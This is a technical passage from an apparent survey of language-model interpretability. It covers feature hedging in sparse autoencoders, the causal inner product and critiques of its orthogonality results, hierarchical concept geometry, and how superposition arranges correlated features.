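Dictionaries for language models have tens of thousands of latents or more, but probably still fewer than the models have features. To measure hedging where nobody knows the true features, Chanin and colleagues added 64 new latents to a trained dictionary, continued training it, and compared it with an unextended copy trained for just as long. If an old latent had absorbed part of a feature that now has its own latent, the old latent's vector should move along the new latent's vector. They tried widths from 128 to 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model whose activations have 2,304 numbers. Hedging fell steeply with width but never reached zero. In one case they added a single latent, which responded to style sheet links in web pages. The old latent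 that changed most responded to the HTML attribute "rel", which those links contain.

Even a dictionary with enough latents can mix features if too few latents may be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (*Sparse but Wrong*, 2025) built a model with 50 orthogonal but correlated features, of which 11 were active on average. An autoencoder restricted to 5 active latents reached a squared error of 2.73 by mixing the features, while the true dictionary had an error of 4.88 under the same restriction. They also proved, for a simple case with two features, that training moves away from the true dictionary even if it starts there. Nearly every latent then contains components of many other features, such as a "French poetry" latent with a negative component of Harry Potter. Steering with such a latent pushes in all of these directions at once.

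They suggest choosing the number of active latents by the average absolute cosine between dictionary vectors. In their artificial models, this average is lowest at about the true number. For dictionaries of 32,768 latents on two small language models, the curve of this average against the number of active latents had its elbow near 200, where the latents also worked best as probes. Many published dictionaries use fewer than 100 active latents.

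In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured these errors on a larger artificial benchmark, placing 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and training dictionaries of 4,096 latents. The best latents detected their features with an average F1 score of 0.88, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms, compared with 0.974 for probes trained with labels. Making the features more correlated improved reconstruction but slightly worsened detection, as one would expect from hedging. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary has found the model's own directions.

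The best dictionaries in that benchmark were matryoshka dictionaries, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones and require each to reconstruct the activation using only its own latents. This discourages absorption, but the small inner dictionaries are prone to hedging. Chanin and colleagues had given the inner levels less weight in training so that the two errors partly cancel. On Gemma 2 2B, matryoshka dictionaries that gave each level three quarters of the weight of the next larger one beat both ordinary dictionaries and standard matryoshka ones on several tests. But no single weighting can cancel the errors for every feature, because some features occur more often than others.

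A measure of hedging can also easily miss it. *HiPACE* (2026) scored hedging by the mismatch between each latent's encoder and decoder vectors, found a median of only 0.014 in the small model Pythia-160m, and concluded that hedging did not explain its results. But hedging shifts both vectors the same way, so they can match closely even in a latent that hedges.

In the artificial models, the feature directions are either orthogonal or overlap in ways unrelated to the correlations, so any overlap that follows the correlations must come from the autoencoder. In a real model, the directions of correlated features might actually overlap, and choosing the dictionary with the lowest average cosine could then favour the wrong dictionary.

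### Telling an artefact from real overlap

Researchers often check a measured direction by computing it twice, from separate halves of the data. *From Stories to Features* (2026) did this for 1,036 concepts, such as warmth versus coldness, to see whether neighbouring directions differ by more than extraction noise. Each half had 500 stories for each end of the scale. This is a sensible test for noise, but it cannot detect an effect of correlation. Both halves of a large set of photographs with a correlation of 0.5 would give nearly the same vector, u + 0.5v, so a wrong direction would look reliable.

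A balanced set is more informative, and researchers can get the effect of one without discarding photographs. They average each of the four combinations separately, compute the difference that a beard makes among people with neckties and among people without, and average the two differences. If the concepts add up as the linear representation hypothesis says, the result is u, whatever the angle between u and v. Vectors measured this way have the same cosine as the writing directions, whether that is 0 or 0.6. An overlap that remains after balancing therefore comes from the model, unless correlations with other, unbalanced concepts contribute to it.

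Balancing is difficult when some combinations are very rare, as they may be. In the 100 biographies, the average for male nurses would come from only two people. Researchers also can balance only the concepts they have labelled. Xenos and colleagues work around missing labels by keeping the parts of a steering vector along which examples of the target concept vary more than examples of other concepts. On their skewed dataset, this reduced the vector's cosine with the topic direction to 0.071 and gave a steering score of 0.543. The method is useful for steering but less useful for deciding whether an overlap is real, because it may also discard a direction that the model uses for both concepts.

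Counterfactual pairs avoid the need for balance. A researcher changes a single concept in an input, as with the time stamps, and subtracts the original activation from the new one. Everything that stays the same cancels, so each pair gives u plus noise. However, it is difficult to change only one thing. Someone who rewrites a nurse's biography to make its subject a man might also change the tone or the length, and if this happens in every pair, averaging will not remove the effect.

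In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) work with data that has no true pairs. They match each activation from examples with the concept to the most similar activation from examples without it, then train a small sparse autoencoder on the differences. When they applied this method to a steering vector for unsafe answers, they found components related to refusing requests, and removing these changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way. However, the matched activations are only approximate pairs and may still differ in some correlated concept.

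Researchers can also remeasure the same model on data with a different correlation. The table gives the cosine between the two difference-in-means vectors when each concept is present half the time.

| Correlation in the data | Writing directions orthogonal | Writing directions with cosine 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| −0.5 | −0.80 | −0.38 |

A single measurement on correlated data reveals little, since 0.80 and 0.95 are both high. Comparing measurements across datasets with different correlations shows how much the sample contributes, and the value at zero correlation is the model's own overlap. Dictionaries can also be sensitive to the data. Dorrell found that real sparse autoencoders satisfy his conditions for an optimal dictionary on their training data, but increasingly fail them as the test data become less similar to the training data.

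The network must stay the same throughout, because correlations in its training data may have given it overlapping directions that it really uses. Erogullari and colleagues also worked with artificial pictures of birds in which each type of beak came with a particular type of tail 70 per cent of the time. They used these pictures both to train their networks and to compute concept vectors, so either step could cause an overlap between beak and tail vectors. Recomputing the vectors in the same networks, using birds with randomly paired beaks and tails, would separate the two explanations.

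## The causal inner product and what its orthogonality shows

Every cosine so far has come from the ordinary dot product, which weights all coordinates of an activation equally. Park, Choe and Veitch argue that nothing in a language model's training justifies this choice, at least at the last layer. They propose measuring angles with a causal inner product, under which causally separable concepts are orthogonal. In their experiments, most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under this measure. Critics replied that it makes almost any two directions look orthogonal, whatever the model has learned.

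### Why training fixes no angles

A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Its layers turn the text so far, x, into a final activation λ(x), the context vector. The model also stores a word vector γ(y) for every entry y in its vocabulary. The dot product of the two is that entry's score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

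P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′)),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Only differences between scores matter. The logarithm of the ratio between two words' probabilities is λ(x)·(γ(y) − γ(y′)).

The probabilities don't change if we replace every word vector γ with Aγ + β and every context vector λ with A^(−T)λ. Here A is any invertible matrix, A^(−T) is the transpose of its inverse, and β is any fixed vector. The new score is λ·γ + λ·A^(−1)β. The extra term is the same for every word, so it cancels when the scores are converted to probabilities.

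For example, let the step from a male word to its female counterpart be g = (1, 0) and the step from English to French be f = (0.6, 0.8), the same numbers as for the beard and the necktie earlier. The linear map that made the beard and necktie directions orthogonal also changes the cosine between g and f from 0.6 to 0, without changing the model's predictions.

The training objective depends on the vectors only through these probabilities, so it does not favour either cosine. A trained model does have definite coordinates, which are the ones researchers measure. Yao and colleagues accept this but point out that such angles are facts about one set of weights, so anyone who attributes them to something more general has to show that they recur across training runs. The starting weights and the details of training may also favour some coordinates over others. Park, Choe and Veitch suggest this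 to explain why ordinary cosines worked better than they expected in one of their models.

### Word directions read, context directions steer

A concept has a direction among the word vectors if the differences within counterfactual pairs, such as γ(queen) − γ(king) and γ(woman) − γ(man), are all positive multiples of a single vector, γ_W. Suppose that the next word is certain to be "king" or "queen". By the formula above, the log-odds of "queen" are then

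λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)) = α λ·γ_W,

where α is a positive number that depends on the pair. So γ_W is a reading direction for contexts, and it does the job of a linear probe. Unlike a fitted probe, it should not pick up correlated concepts, because the words in each pair differ in one respect only.

The context vectors have directions too. Take two openings such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England", which change the odds of a female word but of no causally separable concept. If the differences between such contexts all point the same way, that direction is λ_W. It follows from the log-odds formula that

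λ_W·γ_W > 0 and λ_W·γ_Z = 0

for every concept Z that is causally separable from W. Adding a multiple of λ_W to a context therefore raises the odds of "queen" over "king" and leaves the odds of "roi" over "king" unchanged. This makes λ_W a steering vector without side effects on separable concepts.

Neither result requires γ_W and γ_Z to be orthogonal. In the example, g and f have a cosine of 0.6, yet the vector (1, −0.75) has a dot product of 1 with g and 0 with f, so it changes gender without changing language. It is the same vector that read "beard" without interference from "necktie".

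### Choosing the inner product

An inner product generalises the dot product. Any inner product on vectors of d numbers has the form uᵀMv, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive length. The dot product is the case where M is the identity matrix. Park, Choe and Veitch call an inner product causal if γ_WᵀMγ_Z = 0 for every pair of causally separable concepts. Such concepts are orthogonal under a causal inner product by definition, so their orthogonality is not yet a finding about models.

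It follows from the definition that Mγ_W has a positive dot product with γ_W and a dot product of zero with every γ_Z, which are the two conditions on λ_W. If there are enough separable concepts for their directions to span the space, only one direction meets these conditions, so Mγ_W is the steering direction. M therefore converts a reading direction, which we can compute from word pairs, into a steering direction, which is hard to compute directly because suitable pairs of contexts are hard to find.

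It is impractical to find M by measuring thousands of concepts and solving for a matrix that makes the separable ones orthogonal. Park, Choe and Veitch instead assume that if a word is drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, its readings λ_W·γ and λ_Z·γ for two separable concepts are uncorrelated. A uniform draw counts every vocabulary entry once, so "reine" weighs as much as "the". They deliberately leave out correlations in running text.

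Suppose the directions of d mutually separable concepts span the space, and let G be the matrix whose columns are these directions, each scaled to length 1 under M.

1. The columns are orthogonal and have length 1, so GᵀMG = I. Hence M^(−1) = GGᵀ.
2. The steering directions are the columns of MG. The covariance matrix of their readings across the vocabulary is GᵀM Cov(γ) MG. Under the assumption this is a diagonal matrix, which one can write as D^(−1).
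3. Substituting the first result into the second gives Cov(γ) = GD^(−1)Gᵀ, and so GᵀCov(γ)^(−1)G = D.

By the last equation, the d concepts are orthogonal under Cov(γ)^(−1), whatever D is. But a symmetric matrix has d(d + 1)/2 free entries and orthogonality imposes only d(d − 1)/2 constraints, so the argument leaves d numbers in M undetermined. Park, Choe and Veitch have no principle for choosing them, and set D to the identity, which gives M = Cov(γ)^(−1). Using this inner product is the same as whitening the word vectors and then taking ordinary dot products.

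The convention doesn't affect the right angles between the d concepts, but it does affect other angles. Suppose one concept is the sum of two basis directions and another is their difference. The concepts are orthogonal if both basis directions have the same length, but if the first is twice as long as the second, the concepts' cosine is (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6. Nonzero cosines under the causal inner product, and some of the zeros, therefore depend partly on a convention chosen for convenience.

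A vocabulary of four words illustrates the formula. Let "king" be (0, 0), "queen" (1, 0), "roi" (0.6, 0.8) and "reine" (1.6, 0.8). Their covariance matrix has rows (0.34, 0.12) and (0.12, 0.16), and its inverse has rows (4, −3) and (−3, 8.5). Multiplying g by the inverse gives (4, −3), whose dot product with f is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so the two concepts are orthogonal under the causal inner product. The vector (4, −3) is four times the earlier steering vector (1, −0.75).

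The result depends on the assumption. Suppose the vocabulary had eight entries: three male English, three female French, one male French and one female English. Gender and language would then have a correlation of 0.5, and the same formula would give them a cosine of −0.5, because with two concepts the cosine is always minus the correlation.

The four-word example also shows that orthogonalising steering vectors can make one of them change a second concept. The steering direction for French, (0, 5), and the gender vector, (4, −3), each change only one concept, although their ordinary cosine is −0.6. Removing from (0, 5) its projection onto (4, −3) leaves (2.4, 3.2), which is orthogonal to the gender vector, but steering towards French with it also raises the log-odds of female words by 2.4.

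### The test on LLaMA-2

Park, Choe and Veitch tried the formula on LLaMA-2 7B, an open model from 2023 with 32,000 vocabulary entries and 4,096 numbers in each word vector. They chose 27 concepts, most of them from a standard collection of word analogies, such as verb forms, plurals and opposites. Four others were pairs of languages, and one was word frequency ("bad" and "terrible"). For each concept, they listed counterfactual word pairs, from four for "he"/"his" to 63 for singular and plural, and averaged the differences between the paired words' vectors to get a direction.

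The word lists are noisy. "Princess" has no vector of its own because the model splits it into two tokens. The French words "bas" and "est" have vectors, but the same tokens are also pieces of English words such as "basalt" and "estuary".

To check whether a concept has a direction, the researchers left out one word pair at a time and projected the difference between its two words onto the direction computed from the other pairs. For 26 concepts, the left-out differences lined up with that direction far better than the differences between 100,000 random pairs of words did. The exception was thing/part, with pairs such as "bus" and "seats".

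They then computed the causal inner product for every pair of concepts and plotted the results as a heatmap. Most values were close to zero. The larger ones formed blocks of related concepts, such as the ten concerned with verbs and the four language pairs. Capitalisation also overlapped with every language pair except French/Spanish. This makes sense because German capitalises all nouns and English only proper ones, while French and Spanish have similar rules.

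Surprisingly, ordinary cosines in LLaMA-2 were also near zero for most separable concepts, but the causal inner product improved on them in some cases. For example, it shrank the high cosines between word frequency and many unrelated concepts. English/French had low ordinary cosines with the other language pairs, but under the causal inner product it overlapped with the two that share French. In Gemma-2B, another small open model, the causal inner product still gave a sensible pattern, while ordinary cosines did not.

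The directions also worked for reading and steering. The French/Spanish direction separated random French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones, but the male/female direction did not. The researchers collected 15 openings after which the model's top prediction was "king", then steered the model by adding multiples of Cov(γ)^(−1)γ_W for male/female. After "Long live the", "queen" was the top prediction at a strength of 0.2, and "king" had dropped out of the top five at 0.4. The odds of "King" over "king" did not change. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", "woman" was the top prediction at the highest strength, and "queen" was second.

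These steering results are weaker evidence than the 15 openings might suggest. Scores at the last layer are linear in the context vector, so adding a given vector changes the odds of "queen" over "king" by the same factor in every context. More openings therefore don't strengthen the experiment, which tests whether a direction averaged over 11 male/female pairs works for this particular pair without affecting capitalisation.

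The researchers also checked their assumption. Across the vocabulary, the readings for male/female and English/French were uncorrelated, while those for two verb forms were correlated. But once M = Cov(γ)^(−1), the covariance of two such readings is

γ_Wᵀ Cov(γ)^(−1) Cov(γ) Cov(γ)^(−1) γ_Z = γ_Wᵀ Cov(γ)^(−1) γ_Z,

which is the causal inner product of the two concepts. The check repeats two cells of the heatmap in another form, so it cannot count as separate support.

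### Mammals and animals

Many concepts have no counterfactual pairs. For example, no word differs from "dog" only in not being an animal. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) extended the theory to such categories in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They reason that adding a vector for "animal" to a context should raise the scores of all animal words equally, because otherwise steering towards animals would also favour dogs over cats. The "animal" vector is therefore orthogonal to the difference between the "mammal" and "bird" vectors. With a suitable choice of lengths, it is also orthogonal to the "mammal" vector minus the "animal" vector.

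For example, "animal" could be (1, 0, 0), "mammal" (1, 1, 0) and "bird" (1, 0, 1). The difference between "mammal" and "animal" is (0, 1, 0), which is orthogonal to "animal". But "mammal" has a cosine of 0.71 with "animal" and 0.5 with "bird", because all three share the first component. Forcing "mammal" to be orthogonal to "animal" would reduce it to (0, 1, 0), which represents what sets mammals apart from other animals but not being an animal. Park and colleagues suggest that interpretability methods such as sparse autoencoders should look for "animal" and "mammal minus animal", which are easier to tell apart than "animal" and "mammal".

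They tested the theory on Gemma-2B with 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. For each category, they whitened the word vectors and looked for a direction along which the category's words have nearly the same value, far from the values of other words. They fitted each direction on 70 per cent of the category's words and tested it on the rest. On a scale where members should score 1 and other words 0, the held-out members scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the vectors among the words, the held-out members scored close to 0, so the directions depend on meanings the model has learned.

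Steering along a broad contrast had little average effect on the narrower ones inside it. Adding the plant-to-animal vector raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 on average, but changed the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words by only −0.06. The second change varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.22, which is enough to multiply or divide the odds between two words by more than three.

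### Nonsense categories are orthogonal too

The main criticism came from researchers who reran the published code on word lists that should not have reproduced the original results. A first post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, used emotions and random objects. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) added proofs and a test on random, untrained word vectors.

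In the emotion lists, words for joy were spread around zero along the "sadness" direction. Golechha and colleagues would have expected negative values, since joy and sadness are opposites. Park and colleagues' theory does not predict orthogonality here either, because joy and sadness are both emotions and so, by the reasoning about mammals and birds, should share a component. Sofroniew and colleagues measured ordinary cosine similarity between activations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that it was negative for joy and sadness.

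The nonsense lists had five categories of about a hundred unrelated objects each. One began with a toaster, a penguin and jelly. These categories showed the same orthogonality as the animals. They also formed the geometric figures that the hierarchy study had reported for kinds of animal, with each category at its own corner. Animal categories formed these figures even in the untrained vectors.

The reason is easiest to see in a model with at least as many dimensions as words, where whitening can make all the word vectors orthogonal. Any made-up hierarchy will then satisfy the theorem. Golechha and colleagues imagine a vocabulary of six letters in which a, b and c are "bleggs" and a is also a "lant". After whitening, the six letters can serve as the coordinate axes, so the vector for "blegg" is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0) and the vector for "lant" is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Their difference, (2/3,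 −1/3, −1/3, 0, 0, 0), is exactly orthogonal to "blegg", although neither category means anything.

Real models have far more words than dimensions, so whitening cannot make all word vectors orthogonal. But random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway. To see how nearly, choose coordinates in which one of two random unit vectors is (1, 0, …, 0). The cosine is then the first coordinate of the other vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so each has an average of 1/d, and the cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√d. For LLaMA-2 7B this is

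1/√4096 = 1/64 ≈ 0.016.

The 27 concepts make 351 pairs. If all the directions were random, about 95 per cent of the cosines would lie within 0.031 of zero, and only about one would exceed 0.047 in absolute value. A heatmap of these cosines on a colour scale from 0 to 1 would look blank apart from its diagonal, whether or not the concepts were causally separable.

Whitening also lowers the baseline cosine between random directions. If word vectors varied mainly along 100 of their 4,096 dimensions, two random directions from the same distribution would have a typical cosine of about 1/√100 = 0.1. Whitening spreads the variation evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, which lowers the typical cosine to 0.016. This effect alone could explain part of the improvement over ordinary cosines, such as the smaller overlaps between word frequency and other concepts.

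### What the controls and the blocks add

The hierarchy study includes controls meant to address the same worry, and Lee and colleagues treat its results as a response to the critics. The cosine between a parent category and the difference "child minus parent" should be zero. In one control, Park and colleagues replaced the true parent with a random category and found a cosine far from zero. They took this as a sign that the orthogonality does not just result from the space having many dimensions.

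Lee and colleagues object that the contrast is largely trivial. If a random "parent" r is orthogonal to the child m, then r·(m − r) = −r·r, which cannot be zero. If r and m have equal length, the cosine between r and m − r is −0.71. The control shows that a true parent overlaps with its child more than a random category does. But because every mammal word is also an animal word, the word lists alone could produce this greater overlap, as they did for the "bleggs".

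In a better control, Park and colleagues reduced the overlap between categories by drawing a separate 70 per cent sample of words for each, so that some mammal words no longer counted towards "animal". The cosine stayed near zero with the real word vectors but moved to about −0.2 with shuffled ones, which is about nine times the standard deviation for random vectors in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions. This gap is the best evidence that some of the hierarchical orthogonality comes from what the model learned.

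The result may not extend beyond lists of words. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) applied the same estimator to activations from texts about mathematical structures, in two reasoning models based on Qwen. The cosine between a concept and its parent was nearly the same for true parents (−0.67 to −0.68) as for random ones (−0.70).

| Vectors | Parent | Cosine of parent with "child minus parent" |
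|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, all words | True | Near 0 |
| Gemma-2B, all words | Random category | Far from 0 |
| Gemma-2B shuffled, all words | True | Near 0 |
| Gemma-2B, separate 70% samples | True | Near 0 |
| Gemma-2B shuffled, separate 70% samples | True | About −0.2 |
| Qwen-based models, mathematical texts | True | −0.67 to −0.68 |
| Qwen-based models, mathematical texts | Random concept | −0.70 |

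Another possible defence is that the information lies in the nonzero values, since random directions would give a blank heatmap and LLaMA-2's has blocks that match the meanings of the concepts. But some of these blocks would probably appear in an untrained model too, because the concepts share words. One verb concept includes the pair "accept"/"accepts" and another includes "accept"/"accepted". Both steps start from "accept", so they would overlap even with random word vectors. The earlier steps from English to French and from English to Russian overlap for the same reason, as do language pairs that share French.

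Shared words can't explain all of the overlap. Capitalisation and the language pairs have mostly different word lists. In WordNet, "bird" and "mammal" share few or no words, and the similarity between such siblings disappeared when Park and colleagues shuffled the vectors. These overlaps do come from training, but they are evidence that related concepts overlap, which few people doubted, and not that a model keeps separable concepts apart. Golechha and colleagues argue that showing separation would require inner products clearly smaller than the random baseline. A more telling test would use concepts that are separable but strongly correlated in text, such as gender and profession, but the 27 concepts include no professions.

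### Later extensions

In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) explicitly make the defence based on nonzero values. They computed a direction for each of the 28 pairs of eight Germanic and Romance languages, in three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Most directions whose language pairs had no language in common were nearly orthogonal to each other. The researchers concede that whitening can cause this, so they focus on the exceptions, which follow known similarities between languages.

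Geometry supports their reading, because if all eight languages were equally far from one another, the directions for two pairs with no language in common would be exactly orthogonal. A nonzero value for two such pairs means some languages are closer together than others. For example, the Italian/Portuguese direction partly separates French passages from Spanish ones. Steering with these directions shifted the odds of the next word as Marinov and colleagues expected, but gave them only limited control over the text the models generated.

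The hierarchical pattern may simply come from word co-occurrence. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, studied word2vec, an older method that computes word vectors from how often words appear near each other. They confirmed that words closer together in WordNet co-occur more often. From this they proved that, in idealised trees of categories, the main axes of variation separate broad branches first and finer ones later. In a small tree of organisms, one axis splits animals from plants, and the next ones split birds from fish and flowers from trees. Such axes are always orthogonal. Nava and Wyart found the same pattern in Gemma 2B's word vectors. So the approximate orthogonality in a hierarchy may come from correlations in running text. The causal inner product was supposed to leave these correlations aside, but counting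 every vocabulary entry once doesn't remove them from the word vectors.

Whitening can be useful even where its orthogonality proves little. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that without whitening, sparse autoencoders found no meaningful features in a model's word vectors.

Three of the theory's original proponents have since moved away from a single fixed inner product. In their 2026 paper on the geometry of softmax, Park, Nief and colleagues describe a context by φ(λ), the average word vector weighted by the model's predicted probabilities, and steer by adding a probe β to φ instead of to λ. For a small step, this moves the context vector λ along Cov(γ | λ)^(−1)β, where the covariance uses the same weights. The causal inner product gives the same formula with all words weighted equally, so the two agree only at λ = 0, where the model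 predicts every word with equal probability. Elsewhere, the appropriate angles change with the context. In one example with Gemma-3-4B, they steered verbs towards the third person. Adding the probe to λ shifted probability to the unrelated word "to", while adding it to φ shifted probability from "maintain" to "maintains".

All of these derivations concern the last layer, where softmax acts directly on the activation. Lee and colleagues warn against using them to justify claims about earlier layers, and Park and colleagues call the geometry of internal layers an open question. This restriction matters because steering for sentiment and toward less toxic text works best in the middle layers. Golechha and colleagues add that the original method needs pairs of single words, which do not exist for concepts such as sycophancy and truthfulness. The causal inner product therefore does not justify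 making steering vectors for such traits orthogonal under the ordinary dot product in a middle layer.

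## How a model with few dimensions arranges correlated concepts

On the causal inner product account, overlap between directions depends partly on how one measures angles. Superposition is a different explanation that also applies to middle layers. A model with more features than dimensions must represent some of them with overlapping directions, and training determines which ones. In some experiments, training put correlated concepts at right angles, while in others it made them overlap because the overlap improved the model's output.

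### Packing more features than dimensions

Far more than d directions fit into d dimensions if they only have to be nearly orthogonal. In 4,096 dimensions, a standard bound that Garg and colleagues use guarantees room for about 28,000 directions when the cosine between any two must lie between −0.1 and 0.1. If the cosines may range from −0.2 to 0.2, the bound guarantees room for more than 10¹⁷.

Small overlaps still cause interference. Suppose the directions for "beard" and "necktie" have a cosine of 0.1. A face with a necktie and no beard then gives a beard reading of 0.1 instead of 0. A network can remove this error by adding a negative constant, called a bias, and then applying a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. A bias of −0.1 reduces the false reading to 0. It also lowers the reading for a real beard from 1 to 0.9, which slightly longer vectors can correct.

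Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks learn this trick. Their networks compress a list of feature values z₁, …, z_m into an activation h = z₁a₁ + … + z_ma_m with fewer than m dimensions, and then estimate each value as

ẑᵢ = ReLU(aᵢ·h + bᵢ),

where bᵢ is the bias. Each vector aᵢ serves as both writing and reading direction. With five features in two dimensions, the result depended on how often the features were active. When they were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

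In 2026, Garg and colleagues studied how many dimensions a model needs if at most k of its m concepts can be active at once and linear probes must recover every value to within a fixed error. About k² log m dimensions are enough, and nearly that many are necessary. Adding a ReLU and a bias to the probes barely changes this. More elaborate decoding needs only about k log(m/k) dimensions.

In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained networks like those of Elhage and colleagues on 10,000 independent features, of which 50 were active on average. In narrow networks, some features received almost no vector, even though all features were equally common. Above a critical width, every feature had a vector. The critical width grows roughly in proportion to the number of active features, again multiplied by a logarithm. When some features are more common than others, the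 rare ones are the last to get a vector.

Doubling the number of active concepts roughly doubles the width needed in Guo and colleagues' result and quadruples it in Garg and colleagues'. The results differ because Garg and colleagues require small errors for every possible combination of concepts, including the worst, while Guo and colleagues' networks only minimise the average error. Suppose 16 other concepts are active with a value of 1, and each has a cosine of either 1/64 or −1/64 with "beard". If the signs are random, the interference is typically about √16/64 ≈ 0.06. If all the signs agree, it is 16/64 = 0.25. At the critical width, a feature is only just worth representing, and its representation may still be inaccurate.

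The k² log m bound covers every combination of concepts, so it also holds for correlated ones, whereas the result of Guo and colleagues assumes independent concepts. Neither result predicts which directions will overlap in a trained network. Which ones overlap matters much more when the same concepts keep appearing together, because their interference doesn't average out.

### Correlated pairs in the toy models of 2022

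Elhage and colleagues tested a simple form of correlation. In a correlated set, all features were active or absent together, but each feature's strength was drawn separately. In an anti-correlated set, only one feature could be active at a time.

Correlated features ended up orthogonal when the model had enough dimensions. In one larger network with two sets of correlated features, many directions overlapped, but those within each set were nearly orthogonal. This happens because the ReLU can remove interference from an output that should be zero, but not from one that should be positive, so overlap does the most harm between features that are active together.

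Anti-correlated features tended to point in opposite directions. If "mustache" and "makeup" never appear on the same face, a network can represent both on a single line, as +1 and −1. When one is present, the other gets a negative value, which the ReLU sets to zero. The network loses information only if both appear at once, because they cancel out.

When the network had too few dimensions to keep correlated features at right angles, it placed them as close together as possible. In two dimensions, six features in three correlated pairs formed a hexagon, with the members of each pair side by side. As the researchers made the features active more often, each pair gradually merged into one direction that represented the sum of its two features, and the network no longer recorded the difference between them.

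Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks, and they had no general theory for correlated features. People usually took a simpler idea from their work, that interference is noise and training minimises it.

### When interference helps

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show that this picture is incomplete. Substituting the sum for h into the formula above gives

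ẑᵢ = ReLU(‖aᵢ‖²zᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} (aᵢ·aⱼ)zⱼ + bᵢ).

The first term is the signal from concept i itself, and the sum is the interference from all the other active concepts. The interference is noise if those concepts are unrelated to concept i, but it is evidence that concept i is present if they tend to appear with it.

The eight photographs from earlier show the benefit. The beard and necktie labels agree in six of them. Suppose a model has a single dimension for both attributes. If it stores only the beard, it has to estimate every necktie label as 0.5, which gives an average squared error of 0.25 per photograph. Suppose instead that it subtracts each attribute's average and gives both attributes the writing direction 1/√2. Each estimate is then the average of the two values, half signal and half interference. The estimates are exact for the six photographs where the labels agree. In the other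 two, both estimates are 0.5, for a total squared error of 0.5 per photograph. The average over all eight is 0.125, half the error from storing only the beard.

The same thing works on a larger scale when the covariance matrix of the concepts has low rank, which means that a few underlying factors account for all the variation. In text, the topic of a passage largely determines which of thousands of words appear in it. Consider the network without its ReLU, and measure each zᵢ from its average. Its best strategy is to project the concepts onto their d main axes of variation. If the rank is no more than d, this reconstructs every value exactly, so ẑᵢ = zᵢ and

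interference = (1 − ‖aᵢ‖²)zᵢ.

The interference is now proportional to the correct value and makes up for what is missing from the signal. Real data is only approximately low-rank, so some error remains, and a ReLU with a negative bias can still help by suppressing false positives.

The projection also needs much smaller weights than filtering. Filtering requires each represented concept to have a vector of length about 1, so the squared lengths add up to about the number of represented concepts. For the projection, they add up to exactly the number of dimensions. With 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, the total is 200 for the projection and about 10,000 for filtering if every word is represented. Weight decay, a standard penalty on the sum of squared weights, therefore favours overlap between correlated concepts.

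### Twelve features and ten thousand words

Prieto and colleagues first tested this on 12 artificial features arranged like months, with neighbours active together more often than distant ones. With fewer than six dimensions, a network with a ReLU placed the features around a circle, as a network without one did. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Six dimensions are just enough to give each of the six pairs its own line. With 12 dimensions, every feature was orthogonal to the others, although the correlations in the data were the same throughout.

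They then used real text from a collection of Wikipedia articles. They took the 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out words like "the" and "of", and recorded which ones appeared in each stretch of 20 lines or paragraphs. In training, the network had to compress and then reconstruct each of about 1.6 million such records.

The vectors formed clusters such as verbs, proper names and sports when they had 200 dimensions. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay brought them back. The evidence comes from two-dimensional maps of the vectors. Such maps can exaggerate clusters, though two other mapping methods gave similar pictures.

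Correlations among the 12 months follow the calendar. January, for example, appears more often with February and December than with August. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the vectors for the months formed a circle when projected onto their two main axes of variation. No two vectors were orthogonal, yet a linear decoder recovered which months were present with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. A circle of months can therefore arise from 12 features that each have a single direction, which weakens the months as a counterexample to the strong linear representation hypothesis.

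Interference from related words contributes much of the network's estimate for some words. "Christmas" on its own produced an estimate of only 0.2, where the correct value is 1. Words such as "December" supplied much of the rest, and the other words improved the estimate in 81 per cent of the test records that contained "Christmas". "Beatles" and the band members' surnames gave estimates near zero on their own, but in context the network explained more than half of the variation in each. When a passage contained related words but not "Beatles", the ReLU and bias kept the estimate for "Beatles" down.

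However, constructive interference did not account for most words. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could explain at least half of the variation in only the 522 most frequent words. Another 4,073 reached that level only with the ReLU, and the rest presumably did not reach it at all. Even words that the network reconstructed badly fell into sensible clusters. A word's position may therefore reflect little more than its topic, and does not show that the model represents the concept accurately.

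Concepts can also be arranged meaningfully without being correlated. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to give the direction from one American city to another, using data in which no two cities were correlated. The cities' vectors still contained a map, because the task required the coordinates. Accuracy fell from 98 to 93 per cent when the researchers kept only the coordinates, and to 22 per cent when they removed only the coordinates.

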